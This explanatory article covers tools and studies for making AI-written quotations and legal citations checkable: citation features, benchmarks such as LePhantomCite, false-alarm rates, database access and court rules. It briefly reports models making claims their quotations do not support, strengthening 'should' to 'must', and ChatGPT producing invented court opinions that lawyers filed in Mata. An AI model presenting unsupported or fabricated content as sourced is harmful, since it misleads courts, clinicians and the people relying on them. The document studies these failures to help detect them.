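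Software can also repair a quotation after the model has written it. In *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025), the model copies a passage and software replaces it with the closest match in the source. This works for a phrase of any length, whereas having the model cite sentence numbers can select only whole sentences. Developers can instead restrict the model at each step to tokens that continue the source text, but they usually can't do this through a company's API.

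### Citation features and training to quote

Model providers now offer parts of this design ready-made. With Anthropic's *Citations*, a developer supplies documents and the software splits them into sentences. Claude marks which sentences support a claim, and the software turns those marks into the exact text and its position in the document. Anthropic has guaranteed that citations point to real places in the documents, but not that every claim gets one, and it tells developers who extract data to check for missing citations.

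The guarantee also covers only the document the developer supplied, so if that document is a repealed statute, the user gets an exact quotation of repealed law. Splitting the document into sentences can also separate a rule from its exception, though developers can define their own passages, such as one for each subsection.

Anthropic's launch announcement (2025) quotes the head of Endex, a financial software company, as saying that the feature cut source hallucinations and formatting problems from 10% to 0%. This is a customer's statement in a marketing text, but it is plausible because the design rules out most such errors. In the same announcement, Thomson Reuters, which uses Claude in its CoCounsel legal product, said that its own citation system had been hard to build and maintain.

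Other providers' citations are less specific. OpenAI's *File search* annotations give a file's name, its ID and a number. An OpenAI engineer explained in *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?* that this number marks where the citation belongs in the answer, so it doesn't locate the passage in the source. Google's *File search* may return a page number and any metadata the developer attached to the file, which could include a statute's edition and official link.

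Developers can also train models to quote better. In *When Copying Is Hard*, fine-tuning three small models raised their average rate of exact copying from 51.9% to 91.3% across contracts, scientific articles, code and random strings. Some of this gain probably came from learning the output format, since the score on contracts alone rose from 14% to 95%. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) trained models to quote from their pretraining data by rewarding answers that contained text from trusted sources, which increased the amount of quoted text by up to 130%. This makes more of an answer checkable, but a model quoting from its weights still has no record of which edition the words came from.

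### What an exact quotation leaves wrong

A system that copies perfectly can still choose the wrong passage, or too little of the right one. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested a design in which the model picks line numbers and software rebuilds the text. They used 96 questions about a London hospital's acute care guidelines. Three reviewers found 4.2% of the answers irrelevant and no major omissions, but 29% of the answers included text that the question didn't call for.

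Prompting the same model to select only the smallest safe set of sentences caused a worse problem, major omissions, in 16.7% of answers. Showing the whole subsection of a statute or drug guideline is therefore safer than showing only the most relevant sentence.

What a model writes alongside a quotation is harder to control than the quotation itself. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. Each claim needed a word-for-word quotation that fully supported it. Software checked the wording, and another model judged the support, agreeing well with two human reviewers. The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed. The last column adds claims that became fully supported after a model searched the same guideline sections for the missing evidence.

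| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations were genuine, but most of its claims included details the quotations didn't support. For example, it advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but not the starting week. The last column suggests that most such details were in the guidelines and the model quoted too little. There were only two outright contradictions among about 7,000 claims.

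A low score here therefore usually means that readers can't verify the claim on the spot, and much less often that the claim is false. It is more worrying when the model overstates a recommendation, such as by changing "should" to "must". Claude Opus 5 did this 40 times in 645 claims. In law, the same change could turn a power into a duty. Telling the models to quote support for every point improved most of their scores but did not close the gap.

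### Five checks on a finished document

Most documents that reach a court or a journal don't come from such a system, so someone has to check the citations afterwards. For a case citation, there are five checks, roughly from easiest to hardest.

Checking a quotation from a court decision involves five questions. The first is whether the decision exists, which a database lookup can often settle. The second is whether the case name matches the volume and page. The third is whether the cited page contains the relevant passage, which requires a copy with the official page numbers. The fourth is whether the quotation is exact, which software can test if it has the full text. The last is whether the decision supports the claim, and someone has to read and understand the decision to judge that.

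Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to test how well AI systems do this. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are statements of a case's holding that models wrote for a study by Dahl and colleagues. Liu's team checked these statements by hand. They ran the systems on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts.

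The benchmark scores segments of text, such as a citation, a quotation or a statement of a holding. A flag counts as correct if the flagged text contains the false segment or is part of it. Recall is the share of false segments that the checker flags, precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and F1 combines the two.

GPT-5 with search tools had a recall of 84.4% but a precision of 40.8%, for an F1 of 55.0%. Without tools, its recall was 58.2%. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 had the best F1, 68.8%, with a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%. The next table gives recall for each kind of error.

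| Check | GPT-5 with search | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name matches | 100% | 83.8% |
| The page is right | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation is exact | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The source supports the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Page references don't follow the expected order, mainly because free copies of opinions often lack page numbers. The top row probably makes the task look easier than it is. Liu and colleagues made up citations using court reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a model could reject some of them without searching. Invented citations in real filings usually name a real reporter.

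Both systems are older than the best models of late 2026, which would probably do better. GPT-5 also ran out of its 30 allowed steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, so a higher limit might have helped. But the excerpts had a median of only two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. The GPT-5 system did find more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

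### False alarms when bad citations are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are bad, which is far more than in most real documents. When errors are rarer, a larger share of a checker's flags will be false alarms. If b is the share of citations that are bad, r is recall, and f is the number of false alarms per sound citation, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

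The paper doesn't report f, because it counts flagged segments rather than citations, but we can estimate f from its other figures. The test set should contain about 1,350 citations, and the recall figures imply that 314 segments are false. GPT-5 therefore found about 265 errors and raised about 385 false alarms, or 0.37 per sound citation. Claude Code raised about 60 false alarms, or 0.06 per sound citation.

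Now suppose a law firm checks 1,000 citations, of which ten are bad.

| Checker | Bad citations found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 8 | about 370 | 2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 6 | about 60 | 10% |

Claude Code would still save work, since a person would look at about 65 flags instead of 1,000 citations. But the firm would miss four bad citations, and people may stop taking the flags seriously because nine out of ten would be false alarms.

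Checkers for scientific references have the same problem. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of them invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. If about 0.4% of references are invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, RefChecker would raise about 500 false alarms per 1,000 references to find four invented ones. HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the faulty ones, so its flags were no better than chance. The test used only three documents, and some errors came from the tools misreading the PDFs.

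### Access to the sources

A citation checker can confirm only what it can look up. CourtListener, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, is the main free collection of US court opinions. Liu and colleagues collected briefs containing 27,949 different citations, and CourtListener lookups failed for 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of those used proprietary Westlaw or Lexis identifiers. A program that treated every failed lookup as a fake would therefore wrongly flag about one in ten genuine citations.

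The test excerpts included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25%, and Claude Code about 11%. GPT-5 often searched elsewhere and once found a court document that quoted the missing decision.

CourtListener also doesn't show whether a decision is still good law. The federal courts' own system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. These costs are hardest on people without lawyers, who are also the most likely to rely on a chatbot. In Canada, where CanLII is free, an Ontario tribunal remarked in 2025 that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search", which an American court couldn't assume.

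Official statutes are easier to check in states that authenticate them. Where a state publishes hashes, a quotation system could check the official file's hash before storing the text, so that every quotation traces back to a file the responsible body has authenticated. Without this check, the system may store a faulty reprint and reproduce its errors exactly.

### Court rules and the cost of checking

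US federal courts can punish false citations under an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. Castel relied on that rule in *Mata*. Some judges have added their own requirements. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against print reporters or a traditional legal database. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar rule the same year but decided against it in 2024.

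Liu and colleagues report that some courts also require filers to disclose their use of AI. Judges can use these disclosures to decide where to look, but the citations still have to be verified. Rules that make checking easier are more useful. In 2024 a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without page references. Requiring copies of the cited decisions could also help, provided the copies come from a database. When the lawyers in *Mata* were ordered to provide copies, they submitted opinions that ChatGPT had written.

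The main objection to these checks is that they take up the time that AI saved. Lawyers in at least three cases told courts that they had not checked AI-generated citations carefully because they lacked time. The work then falls on opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. None of the studies above timed the checking, but a rough calculation supports the objection. The documents in Liu and colleagues' drafting experiment averaged about 11 citations. At one minute each, confirming that the cases exist takes 11 minutes. Reading enough of the cases to confirm that they support the claims might take 15 minutes each, or nearly three hours in all.

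But lawyers had to read the cases they cited before AI, so most of those three hours would have been needed anyway. AI adds the work of confirming that a case exists and that its name, page and wording are right, and software can do most of this by copying the details from a reliable database. An exact quotation beside each claim can also shorten the reading, if it covers the whole claim. In the test of clinical guidelines, the best model gave such a quotation for only 78% of its claims, and a reader would have to open the source for the rest.
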